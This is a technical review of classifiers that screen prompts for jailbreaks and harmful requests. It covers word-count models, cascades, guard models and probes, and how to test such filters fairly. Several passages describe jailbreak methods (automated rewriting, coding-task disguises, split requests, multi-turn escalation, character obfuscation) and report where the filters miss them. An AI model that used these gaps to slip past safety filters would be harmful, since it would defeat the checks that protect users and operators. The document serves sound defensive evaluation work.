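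LightGBM is no faster than Gemma, but it costs a fifth as much because it runs on a machine without a graphics processor (GPU). Such a machine rents for $0.202 an hour, compared with $1.006 for one with a GPU. The cost comparison is rough because the researchers timed the models on different hardware from the machines whose prices they used. It also assumes that a GPU handles one prompt at a time, and processing prompts in batches would probably narrow the gap.

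At a million prompts a day, replacing Gemma with the SVM saves about $13 a day. Few operators would accept many more missed attacks to save that amount. The saving matters more for a service with a billion prompts a day, or for an operator with no GPU.

### Confident errors on unseen vocabulary

On unseen sources, LightGBM caught only 26.0% of the harmful prompts. A word that never occurred in training has no coordinate in the TF-IDF vector, so the classifier can't use it. Suppose a linear classifier converts its weighted sum into a probability of harm:

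$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\sum_i w_i x_i - b)}}$$

If training has set the cut-off *b* to 2, a prompt made up entirely of unknown words has a sum of 0 and gets a probability of 0.12, whatever the request is. LightGBM has much the same problem, because its trees treat an unknown word as an absent one. In "What is the way to swipe a billfold?", "swipe" and "billfold" might be the only unknown words. If the other words are more common in harmless prompts, the probability falls below 0.12. This low score looks confident, although it is based on hardly any evidence.

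Majhi and colleagues call this confident miscalibration and attribute it to unfamiliar vocabulary. Prompt length may also have contributed. Jailbreak templates tend to be much longer than plain requests, and the classifiers took prompt length as an input, so they could have learned that short prompts are usually harmless. Repeating the test without the length measures would help separate the two explanations.

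At most 60% of the harmful prompts from unseen sources seem to have received confident harmless verdicts, rather than the 72.2% that the paper reports. The paper's figure includes all 2,307 harmful prompts that LightGBM missed when it ran behind a list of text patterns. But LightGBM was unsure about at least 397 of these and passed them to a later check, which caught them. That leaves at most 1,910 confident misses.

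### Why a cascade recovers only part of the loss

A cascade runs a classifier that needs little compute on every prompt, and one that needs more only when the first classifier's score is inconclusive. GuardChain, Majhi and colleagues' cascade, uses a list of text patterns first and LightGBM second. LightGBM blocks prompts that score above 0.65, allows those that score below 0.35, and sends the rest to Mamba.

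On unseen sources, Mamba received 20.3% of the prompts and raised the F1 from 0.435 to 0.573. It caught 397 more harmful prompts and added 4 false alarms. Most of the harmful prompts that LightGBM had missed scored below 0.35, so they never reached Mamba. In the example above, the prompt with a probability of 0.12 would pass without a second check. One known word that added 1.5 to the sum would raise the probability to 0.38 and send the prompt to Mamba.

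The operator can widen the band of uncertain scores, but this gives up much of the saving in compute. In a separate run on obfuscated text, with an SVM as the first-stage classifier, a band from 0.45 to 0.55 sent 6% of the prompts to Mamba and gave an F1 of 0.49. Widening the band to 0.15 to 0.85 raised the F1 to 0.82 but sent 55% of the prompts to Mamba.

On familiar sources, the cascade did worse than LightGBM alone, with an F1 of 0.911 instead of 0.968, or about 400 extra mistakes on 5,924 prompts. The text patterns probably caused most of these mistakes by blocking harmless prompts, since they classified 18% of the cases before LightGBM could score them. Shire and Kim's hand-written patterns also blocked harmless prompts.

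One argument for the cascade is that the SVM and Mamba make different mistakes: only 23% of their errors on familiar sources were on the same prompts. But Mamba can correct an error only if the SVM passes the prompt on, so it matters more whether the cascade can detect when the SVM is likely to be wrong. The share of unknown words in a prompt could be a better signal of this than the SVM's score. Majhi and colleagues suggest something similar for obfuscated text but leave it to future work.

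### Mamba's score on unseen sources

The paper's strongest claim is that Mamba handles all three tests and that its F1 of 0.981 on unseen sources shows it has learned the intent behind attacks. A filter that flags every prompt would score slightly higher. The test set has 3,196 harmful prompts and only 100 harmless ones, so false alarms barely affect F1. Recall and the number of false alarms are more informative. For the first three classifiers below, the false-alarm counts are calculated from the published precision and recall.

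| Classifier | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms among 100 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 26.0% | 3 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 47.9% | about 19 |
| Gemma-2B | 66.5% | about 22 |
| Mamba-130M | 97.5% | 42 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100 |

Mamba's precision of 0.987 and recall of 0.975 imply about 40 false alarms, and it cleared only 58 of the 100 harmless prompts, according to an appendix to the paper. It flags 97.5% of harmful prompts and 42% of harmless ones, so it does distinguish the two classes, but few operators could use a filter that blocks so many harmless requests. Ordinary traffic might produce fewer false alarms, because all 100 harmless prompts come from JBB Behaviors, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on similar themes. With so few prompts, the 42% also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

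More seriously, Mamba may have been trained on the sources that were meant to be unseen. Majhi and colleagues trained a single version of Mamba and used it in all three tests. They say only that the last stage of training used about 510,000 jailbreak and obfuscated samples, more than ten times as many as the nine collections contain, and don't state that they left out the five test collections. If those samples included the training prompts from the familiar-source test, which mixes all nine collections, then Mamba had already been trained on about 70% of the prompts in the "unseen" test.

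To show how much this would matter, the table gives the other classifiers' F1 on the same five collections after training on the other four and after training on the mixture of all nine.

| Classifier | Trained on four collections | Trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.412 | 0.991 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.645 | 0.969 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.795 | 0.997 |

The LightGBM score of 0.991 comes from a side experiment whose training data isn't specified, but the obvious explanation is that the model was trained on all nine collections. Mamba's score of 0.981 is consistent with the right-hand column, where a word-counting classifier scores slightly higher, so it is not good evidence that Mamba recognises new kinds of attack. The cascade's improvement from 0.435 to 0.573 depends on Mamba, so it may also be overstated.

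The results for Gemma and DeBERTa are more reliable evidence that contextual representations help. After training on the four collections, Gemma caught two and a half times as many harmful prompts from new sources as LightGBM. It also raised about seven times as many false alarms, so part of its lead may come from a lower threshold for flagging prompts. Comparing the two at the same false positive rate would show how large Gemma's advantage is.

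### Obfuscated text

LightGBM scored 0.948 on obfuscated text and Gemma scored 0.687, which is surprising because altered characters turn known words into unknown ones. Character sequences partly explain the gap. If a user misspells "wallet" as "wallat", a vector of whole words loses the word, but two of its four three-character sequences, "wal" and "all", remain. This fits the SVM results, where character features scored higher than word features (0.933 to 0.910).

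But the training data probably matters more. In the same side experiment, LightGBM scored only 0.346 on obfuscated text, probably because it was trained on clean prompts, whereas its 0.948 came after training on obfuscated ones. The obfuscated dataset has its own 27,641 training prompts, and LightGBM's threshold differs between the clean and obfuscated versions, which supports this reading. Gemma and DeBERTa appear to have trained on clean prompts only. If so, the fair comparison is between Gemma's 0.687 and LightGBM's 0.346, and Gemma is far better. Mamba, whose training included obfuscated prompts, scored 0.927.

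A classifier that needs little compute can handle altered characters well if it has been trained on them. An operator can also undo some alterations before counting words, for example by deleting invisible characters.

### What the classifiers learn from words

A word-count filter could score high because it recognises harm, or because the harmful and harmless texts in a dataset happen to use different words. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, compared word counts with probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal vectors. With Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, the probes reached an AUC of 0.976 for toxicity, 0.974 for jailbreaks and 0.975 for sentiment. TF-IDF, which is based on word counts, reached between 0.90 and 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreaks but only 0.834 on sentiment.

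Sentiment depends heavily on context, since calling a film "dull" is criticism but calling it "never dull" is praise. Whether a prompt is harmful also depends on context, as the prevention and negation examples show, but datasets of toxic prompts and jailbreaks apparently contain few such prompts. A neural filter's high score on those datasets is therefore weak evidence that it uses context.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) tests how well classifiers label the capabilities a model would need to answer a query. It compares the same kinds of representation, though it doesn't test for harm. The table gives the share of queries for which every label was right, both for ordinary queries and for 220 with misleading wording.

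| Representation | Ordinary queries | Misleading queries |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Word sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| E5 sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |

The sentence embeddings did no better than the bag of words on misleading queries. Replacing TF-IDF with a general-purpose encoder may therefore do little to fix a filter that depends on suspicious vocabulary. The vectors from inside a large language model did better, but two fifths of the misleading queries were still misclassified.

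For harmful requests, even those vectors can fail. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest. With vectors from the middle layer of Gemma 3 4B, performance fell from 99.7% on familiar data to 38.4% on unfamiliar data. Vectors from the first layer, where the network has barely begun to mix information between words, gave 94.2% on the familiar data. This again suggests that individual words are enough to do well on a standard test.

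A word-count filter can also learn a style of writing. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) trained a TF-IDF classifier to detect harmful answers rather than harmful requests. None of the 50 features that counted most towards harm referred to anything harmful, and 32% were phrases typical of instructions, such as "start by" and "you should". Words like "unfortunately" and "references" counted towards safety. In one false alarm, the classifier flagged a refusal that listed sources of help after the words "here are".

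This classifier also performed poorly. On answers from Gemma, about 2% of which were harmful, its AUC was 0.670, but the area under its precision–recall curve was only 0.051. A random ranking would score about 0.02, so the classifier had little practical use. The labels may partly explain why it emphasised style. Luo and Gowda labelled the answers with automatic rules, one of which checked for "harmful or instruction-like behaviour", so a classifier that learned to spot instructions was partly reproducing its labels. Yet only 3 of the 16 harmful answers from another model, DistilGPT2, contained any of four typical instructional phrases, so the style wasn't a reliable sign of the label.

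A classifier can also score well by learning the style of the test data. Majhi and colleagues wrote templates for 500 conversations. Each conversation begins with an academic question and becomes more specific until the fifth turn asks for something harmful. LightGBM flagged every conversation, 96% of them by the second turn. The SVM flagged 71% of them only at the last turn. Majhi and colleagues acknowledge that LightGBM may have recognised the wording of the templates. They wrote no harmless conversations for comparison, so the test can't show whether LightGBM would also flag a student who asked similar opening questions.

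### When labels are scarce

Pretraining helps more when the operator has few labelled prompts. Majhi and colleagues trained their TF-IDF classifiers on about 28,000 prompts. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, used 694, of which 504 were attacks or harmful requests. They compared logistic regression on TF-IDF vectors, the same classifier on sentence embeddings from a fixed BGE encoder, and two fine-tuned models from the BERT family. The table gives the average F1 of the harmful and harmless classes on familiar sources and on new ones (HarmBench for harmful requests and Alpaca for ordinary instructions), along with recall on the new sources at a 1% false positive rate.

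| Classifier | F1, familiar | F1, new | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.595 | 0.496 | 11.1% |
| BGE embeddings | 0.830 | 0.717 | 18.7% |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.748 | 43.6% |
| DeBERTa | 0.935 | 0.753 | 33.7% |

Here TF-IDF does much worse even on familiar sources, although part of the gap comes from the threshold. Its AUC there is 0.896 despite an F1 of only 0.595, and the researchers had just 149 prompts for choosing a threshold, 41 of them harmless. CoCoTen's word-count baselines also learned almost nothing from a handful of labels. A pretrained encoder already places related words close together, so a classifier that uses one can learn from a few hundred examples and still handle words that don't appear in them.

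The ranking changed when Akinrele and Gowda tested the detectors on 339 prompt injections mixed with 339 prompts from NotInject, a collection of harmless requests that contain words typical of attacks. TF-IDF now had the best average F1 of all the detectors, 0.808. Adding hand-written flags for attack phrases to the same classifier lowered its average F1 to 0.621. At a false positive rate of 5%, the flags reduced recall from 54.5% to 4.7%, because so many of the harmless prompts triggered them.

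TF-IDF's success here seems to conflict with Shire and Kim's experiment, in which a TF-IDF classifier flagged between a third and a half of the difficult harmless prompts. Their classifier had learned from about 27,000 prompts and had given suspicious words high weights. A classifier trained on 694 prompts may never give many of those words high weights, so their presence in NotInject wouldn't cause false alarms. The injections and the harmless prompts also come from different collections, and TF-IDF may partly be detecting which collection a prompt came from. Akinrele and Gowda themselves suggest that the test's wording contains strong clues. Good results on one set of tricky prompts are therefore not enough reason to choose a word-count filter.

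### Guard models and production classifiers

Many operators use a guard model as supplied instead of training their own. Majhi and colleagues ran six such models on their three test sets without further training. The table omits one, Llama Guard 3. Recall and false positives are measured on the mixture of all nine collections. The false positive rates for WildGuard and ShieldGemma are calculated from the published precision and recall.

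| Model | Recall | False positives | F1, all nine | F1, five collections | F1, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 95.2% | 64.5% | 0.757 | 0.901 | 0.527 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 80.3% | 53% | 0.709 | 0.899 | 0.628 |
| ProtectAI | 61.0% | 9.5% | 0.721 | 0.004 | 0.695 |
| Prompt Guard | 99.1% | 95% | 0.703 | 0.984 | 0.085 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 28.6% | 2.5% | 0.437 | 0.033 | 0.373 |

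Four of the models behave very differently despite having similar F1 scores on the nine collections. Their scores are only slightly higher than the 0.697 that a filter would get by flagging everything. Prompt Guard blocks nearly every prompt, while ProtectAI's model lets most harmless prompts through and misses two fifths of the attacks. On the five collections of mostly plain requests, Prompt Guard has the highest F1 because it flags all 100 harmless prompts along with the harmful ones. ProtectAI's model almost never flags these requests because its developers trained it to detect prompt injection.

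These results don't show that word counts are better than guard models, because the word-count classifiers were trained on prompts from the same nine collections. The guard models were trained on other data, often with a different definition of what to block. On the five collections, WildGuard caught 82.7% of the harmful prompts with about 40 false alarms, while LightGBM caught 26.0% after training on the other four.

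Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of zero on all three test sets. Majhi and colleagues call this the correct result, because the model is designed to detect harmful content and most jailbreak templates contain none on the surface. That can't explain the zero on the five collections, which consist largely of openly harmful requests. Shire and Kim measured an F1 of 0.57 for the same model on prompt injections, which it wasn't designed to detect either. It seems more likely that Majhi and colleagues ran the model incorrectly or misread its output.

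Akinrele and Gowda found equally uneven results when they tested the injection scanner in LLM Guard, an open toolkit for production systems. The scanner is a newer version of ProtectAI's model. On a standard set of 3,986 prompts, half of them injections, its average F1 was 0.724, close to the 0.730 of the best detector they had trained, and it ranked the prompts better than the other detectors in that comparison. On the set that included NotInject, its average F1 was 0.454, and it caught only 0.3% of the injections at a false positive rate of 5%.

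Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-known production systems. As Akinrele and Gowda describe them, the 2025 version uses one trained classifier on requests to the language model and another on its answers, to resist jailbreaks without refusing too many ordinary requests. The later version assesses the whole exchange, so it can judge an answer together with the request that led to it. It also reduces computing costs with a cascade that includes probes of the model's internal vectors. This cascade shouldn't fail whenever a request uses new words, as GuardChain's does, although *False Sense of Security* shows that probes can depend on vocabulary too.

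Many of the strongest production classifiers are proprietary, as Akinrele and Gowda point out, so outside researchers can rarely test them on the same prompts as TF-IDF or an open guard model. A company's own results may also cover a narrower set of harms and a different mix of harmless traffic. An operator choosing between a production classifier and a word-count filter needs to test both on its own requests, at the same false positive rate.

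## How to test a filter

The same filter can look nearly perfect in one test and almost useless in another, because the result depends heavily on where the test prompts come from and how the tester sets the threshold. In a good test, the tester chooses both the prompt sources and the method for setting the threshold before seeing any scores.

### Holding out a whole dataset

Developers often pool prompts from several public datasets, shuffle them and hold some out for testing. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates a classifier's scores. The study pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and prompt injections, along with ordinary instructions and emails. The main classifier is a probe, in this case logistic regression on the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B.

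In ordinary cross-validation, the tester divides the shuffled prompts into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, repeating until each part has been tested. Under this test, the probe's AUC was 0.996. Fomin then ran a leave-one-dataset-out test, training on all the datasets but one and testing on the one left out, for each dataset in turn. The AUC fell to 0.912, so the chance that a harmless prompt outranks a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. With three other language models, AUCs fell from 0.998 or 0.999 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

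The figure of 0.912 combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers (Fomin merged two of the datasets). These scores may not share a scale, so part of the drop could come from that mismatch rather than from poor ranking. But inconsistent scores would also be a problem for an operator who uses one threshold for all traffic.

The size of the drop varied greatly between datasets. The table shows the probe's accuracy on six of them.

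| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy, same dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so the small gaps in the last two rows mean little. The 25-point gap for jayavibhav is too large to dismiss as a sampling difference.

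Even this test can be too easy if a similar dataset stays in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests. When Fomin held out only one of them, the probe caught about 70% of the held-out prompts, compared with about 45% when both were held out. Duplicates cause a similar problem, because leaving out one dataset doesn't remove copies of its prompts from the others. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact duplicates in another dataset. A tester should delete duplicates first and hold out related datasets together.

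Testing a filter on new sources requires a record of where each prompt came from. JailbreakDB, a collection described in *SoK*, labels the source of each of its 445,752 jailbreak prompts and 1,094,122 harmless ones. Some labels name an attack method or a larger collection instead of a single dataset, so the tester has to check what each label covers. The test also needs plenty of harmless prompts, which the unseen-source test by Majhi and colleagues lacked.

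### Learning the dataset instead of the attack

Six of Fomin's 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts, and five contain only harmless ones. Any feature that identifies one of these 11 datasets therefore also predicts the label.

Suppose a harmful dataset has 1,000 prompts, 900 of which begin with "Write", and a harmless dataset has 1,000 emails, none of which do. A classifier that uses only the first word can get 1,900 of the 2,000 right, so its accuracy on a shuffled test will be about 95%. On a third dataset, where half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones begin with "Write", its accuracy is 50%. The classifier has learned nothing about harm, but it scores well on the shuffled test because the shortcut works as well on the test prompts as on the training prompts.

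Real datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time with the model's raw internal vectors, and 96.6% with features that a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits such vectors into more interpretable parts) extracted from them. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The shortcut is easiest to learn from single-class datasets, but they aren't the only cause of the gap. Accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes.

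To find features that work only as shortcuts, Fomin compares each feature's weight with and without each dataset. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature *j* after training on everything and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset *i*, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A retention near 1 means the weight doesn't depend on any one dataset. Fomin treats a value below 0.5 as a sign of a shortcut, and 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights fell below it. An operator could also calculate retention for the words in a TF-IDF classifier. If "tutorial" had a weight of 2 with all the datasets and 0.2 without one of them, its retention would be at most 0.1, and the word would probably be a marker of that dataset.

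Shortcuts are easier to detect than to remove. Deleting the 14 features changed the average AUC by only 0.001, apparently because the classifier relied on other features instead. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight and penalising the classifier for information that identifies the dataset. These remedies changed accuracy on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from removing the 16 directions in the vectors that best identified the dataset. This raised accuracy on one dataset by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack.

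### Evidence for text filters

Fomin's figures are mainly for probes, so we can't use them to predict how far a text filter's score would fall. But word counts and sentence embeddings also reflect topic, format and style, which can identify a dataset. Fomin compared text embeddings directly and found an average similarity of 0.635 between prompts from the same dataset and 0.545 between prompts from different ones. Test prompts from the same dataset as the store would therefore score about 0.09 higher on average, whether or not they are harmful. This is a large difference for a similarity filter, since Alanova and colleagues nearly tripled their filter's recall on one benchmark by lowering its threshold by 0.065. A shared source may also have helped Pingua et al.'s filter.

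Fomin also tested a method that resembles a similarity filter. It measures a prompt's distance from the average malicious vector and from the average harmless one, adjusting for how widely the vectors spread in each direction. On held-out datasets its accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for the probe. It beat the probe on AdvBench (94.4% to 90.8%) but caught only 34.0% of a set of prompt injections in emails, compared with 71.4% for the probe. Both methods used the model's internal vectors, so they differed only in the decision rule. Comparing prompts with an average seems to work for openly harmful requests but to fail when only a few lines of an ordinary message are harmful.

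### When harmful requests are rare

Public test sets are often about half harmful, while harmful requests may be a tiny share of an operator's traffic. If a share π of requests is harmful, a filter with recall *R* and false positive rate *F* has a precision of

$$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and that the filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. A million requests then include 1,000 harmful ones, of which the filter blocks 950, and 999,000 harmless ones, of which it blocks 9,990. Its precision is 950 / 10,940, or about 8.7%, so it blocks more than ten harmless requests for each harmful one. The same filter looks very different with other shares of harmful requests:

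| Harmful share of requests | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 91.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 49.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

With one harmful request in 1,000, even perfect recall would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. To reach 50%, the filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.095%. A precision of 8.7% may still be acceptable if flagged requests only go to a slower second check, but it would be hard to defend if every flag meant a refusal.

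Measuring such low rates takes many harmless prompts. If a filter blocks none of *n* harmless test prompts, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false positives.

### Equal false positive rates

Lowering a filter's threshold can raise its recall, so a comparison of two filters means little unless both have the same false positive rate. Fomin compared the probe with Meta's Prompt Guard 2. The table shows the share of attacks that each detected, with the probe at its default threshold and at a threshold that matches Prompt Guard's false positive rate.

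| Detector | False positives | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injections in outside text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| Probe, default | 6.8% | 69.7% | 71.2% | 66.7% |
| Probe, matched | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% |

At equal false positive rates, the probe detects somewhat more harmful requests than Prompt Guard but only about half as many of the other attacks. At its default threshold, it appears far better at everything. Fomin writes in the introduction that the probe leads Prompt Guard on injections in outside text at matched rates, but the matched-rate figures show the opposite.

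AUC can't replace this comparison, because it averages over all false positive rates, including ones no operator would accept. Suppose every attack of one kind scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%. The AUC is 0.92, but a threshold that allows 5% false positives is higher than all of these attacks' scores, so the filter catches none of them.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found a case almost this extreme. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals on 12 kinds of jailbreak. One kind adds a specially constructed ending to the request. On Llama 3, a detector called MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for this kind but caught only 0.2% of the attacks at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives. Averaged over all 12 kinds, its AUC was 0.962, and it caught 17.4% of attacks at a threshold meant to allow 1% false positives.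 A tester should therefore report recall for each kind of attack at a stated false positive rate.

### Fixing the threshold beforehand

The tester can set the threshold from harmless prompts alone. For a false positive rate of α, the tester chooses the score that a fraction α of these prompts exceed. With 10,000 harmless prompts and an α of 1%, the threshold falls just below the 100 highest scores. The tester then keeps the threshold fixed and measures the actual false positive rate on other harmless prompts.

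The prompts have to resemble real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues first set thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions written for training models, and aimed for 5% false positives. On real users' prompts from ToxicChat, MTK's false positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. They also tested perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. It needs no probe or stored examples, but its false positive rate was still 12.2% to 17.4%.

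When Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds on real prompts instead, the false positive rate came much closer to 5%, but recall fell. For a linear probe on Llama 2, average recall across attack types dropped from 95.4% to 70.5%. Much of its earlier recall came from a threshold that was too low for real traffic.

Choosing the threshold after seeing the test results is even worse. In Fomin's experiments, the best threshold for the probe ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. A tester who picked the best threshold for each dataset would report results that no operator could reproduce, because operators don't know which dataset the next request will resemble. Akinrele and Gowda avoided this by not using any prompts from new sources to set the threshold, train the model, design features or choose the model.

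The stored examples need to stay fixed too. MTK compares each prompt with 800 malicious and 800 harmless examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious ones with examples of the attack that MTK had missed on Llama 3, and set the threshold again. Detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 kinds of attack fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the added attack from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average detection of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.

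A text filter may react less strongly than MTK to new examples, since MTK uses the order in which stored examples rank by distance at each layer. But any new entry that raises the scores of harmless requests forces the threshold up, which can lower recall on other attacks. An operator who adds examples of one jailbreak should rerun the test on every jailbreak.

A lucky selection of examples can also make a detector look better than it is. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with about 50 random set-ups. The set-up they released publicly had the highest average AUC for three of the four language models and the second highest for the fourth. They don't suggest a reason. Results from several random selections would give a fairer picture than results from one.

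### Testing with matched sets

Held-out datasets can show that a filter fails, but they seldom show why. XSTest and PIDS-Bench test for over-blocking, and label flip rates measure sensitivity to paraphrase, but a filter can improve on either by getting worse at the other. A matched set tests both at once with several versions of the same request:

| Version | Example | Right verdict | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
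| Original | How can a stalker track a parent? | Block | Recall |
| Paraphrase | What could a stalker do to follow a mum or dad? | Block | Share of blocked originals whose paraphrase the filter also blocks |
| Reordered | How can a parent track a stalker? | Allow | Share of pairs with both verdicts right |
| Negated | Do not tell me how a stalker can track a parent | Allow | Share of pairs with both verdicts right |
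| Harmless, same vocabulary | How can a parent stop a stalker tracking them? | Allow | Share of pairs with both verdicts right |

Each pair in the last three rows consists of the harmless version and the original. Scoring the harmless versions alone would reward a filter that allows everything. A filter that treats every request alike gets no pairs right, and a bag-of-words filter gets none of the reordered pairs right.

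The tester should also report the share of sets in which all five verdicts are right. A filter that allows everything gets 60% of the individual requests right but none of the sets completely right. If a filter has a 90% chance of being right on each request, independently of the others, it gets 59% of the sets completely right.

The test also needs harmful requests with a changed word order or a negation, so that the type of edit doesn't predict whether a request is harmful. Examples are "How can a parent be tracked by a stalker?" and "How can a stalker track a parent and not get caught?"

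The original requests should come from datasets that were not used in the store or the training data, and all versions of a request have to stay on the same side of the split. At least two people should assign the verdicts without seeing any scores. It also helps to take some of the harmless versions from real users, because progress on prompts written for a test may not carry over to real traffic, as Shire and Kim found.

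As before, the tester sets the threshold using ordinary harmless traffic, and does so before scoring any matched set. Two fifths of the requests in these sets are harmful, so a threshold tuned on them would suit a mix of requests that no operator receives. For the same reason, the tester can't use the sets to estimate precision in everyday use.

After recording the verdicts, the tester can use the raw scores to find out why the filter misjudged a pair. If the harmful request scores higher than its harmless partner but both fall on the same side of the threshold, another threshold would separate them, though it might misjudge other pairs. If the harmless request scores higher, no threshold can get both right, and the operator needs different vectors or a different decision rule.

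The versions in a set aren't independent, so the sample size is the number of sets. If a filter classifies every version correctly in 60% of 200 sets, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way.

### Filtering requests and filtering answers

A filter can also check the model's answer, where some attacks are much easier to recognise. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested six filters on prompts, answers or both. They disguised 417 harmful prompts with ten jailbreak methods and sent them to seven language models. The table shows results for Llama Guard as the filter and GPT-4o as the model.

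| Attack | Succeeds without a filter | Request flagged | Answer flagged | Neither flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model keeps rewriting the request (PAIR) | 54% | 38% | 25% | 48% |
| Request disguised as a coding task (CodeChameleon) | 71% | 39% | 85% | 13% |
| Request split into parts (DrAttack) | 36% | 66% | 75% | 17% |
| Gradual escalation over several turns (Crescendo) | 43% | 95% | 11% | 4% |

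Checking the answer works far better than checking the request against the disguised coding task, presumably because the harmful content is hidden in the request but visible in the answer. Checking the request works better against gradual escalation. The two checks together still miss almost half of the PAIR attempts.

A low flag rate for answers isn't always a failure, since many answers are refusals, which a filter should let through. But 43% of the escalation attacks succeeded and Llama Guard flagged only 11% of the answers, so at least 32% of the attempts produced a harmful answer that it didn't flag. The last column also includes attempts that the model refused. One attack never succeeded against Qwen 2.5, yet 27% of its attempts got past OpenAI's moderation filter at both stages. The most useful figure would be the share of attempts that draw a harmful answer and get past every filter.

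Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one of six filters can detect nearly every attack they tried. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because one of the filters, Prompt Guard, flagged all the harmful prompts in their undisguised form but also all 417 harmless prompts on matching topics. Llama Guard flagged 96% of the harmful prompts and 6% of the harmless ones, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 flagged 99% of the harmful prompts and 14% of the harmless ones. The false alarms included a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved.

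Some of those labels are debatable. The prompts labeled harmless include a request for instructions on accessing a cash machine remotely, which many operators would want to block. Running a filter at both stages adds false alarms. If each stage wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges, the two together block up to 2%.

### What the request leaves open

Even if a filter classifies every request correctly, its classifications don't show how the model will respond. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) sent 6,000 prompts to seven open models and used another model to judge whether each answer complied with a malicious request. On a sample of 1,050 answers, the judge agreed with two human labellers 95.4% and 92.6% of the time. Although 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, only 3.7% of the 41,944 answers were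 harmful. The prompt's label matched the judgement of the answer in 50.46% of cases.

This result is weaker evidence against request filters than it seems. Because 53% of prompts were malicious but only 3.7% of answers were harmful, the prompt and answer labels could have matched in at most about 50.7% of cases. The figures imply that only around 50 of the 1,535 harmful answers followed a prompt labelled harmless, so a filter that blocked exactly the prompts labelled malicious would have prevented about 97% of the harmful answers.

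It would also have blocked many requests that the models handled safely. This matters less where the model refused, because the user would not have received help anyway. The labels also mix two meanings. About five sixths of the malicious prompts come from collections of prompt injections, where the label means an attempt to override instructions. A model can often respond to such an attempt without causing harm.

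A more basic limit is that the models fail on different prompts. Only 509 prompts drew a harmful answer from any of the seven models. Of these, 159 drew one from a single model and 18 from all seven. A filter that blocked exactly these 509 prompts for every model would stop about 3,560 exchanges, of which 1,535 were harmful, a precision of 43%. No filter that reads only the request and treats all seven models alike could catch every harmful answer with higher precision. An operator with a single model could do better by labelling requests according to how that model responds, but would have to repeat the labelling whenever the model changed.

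Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers on requests together with answers. When the classifiers were given both, the area under the precision–recall curve was between 0.65 and 0.89, compared with about 0.04 for random ranking. When they were given only the request, it was between 0.05 and 0.51, though four of the five still caught 59% to 67% of the harmful exchanges, and slightly under half of their flags were correct. These request-only figures probably understate how well a request filter can perform, because none of the classifiers was trained on requests alone.

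The classifiers can check an answer before it is complete. With only the first 30% of it, they reached about 85% to 95% of their full-answer scores. An operator could therefore filter the request first, check the answer while the model is writing it, and stop the model if the answer turns harmful. Mishra and colleagues didn't run such a system from start to finish. Users might also see some harmful text before the model stopped, unless the operator held back the beginning of each answer until the first check, which would cause a short delay.
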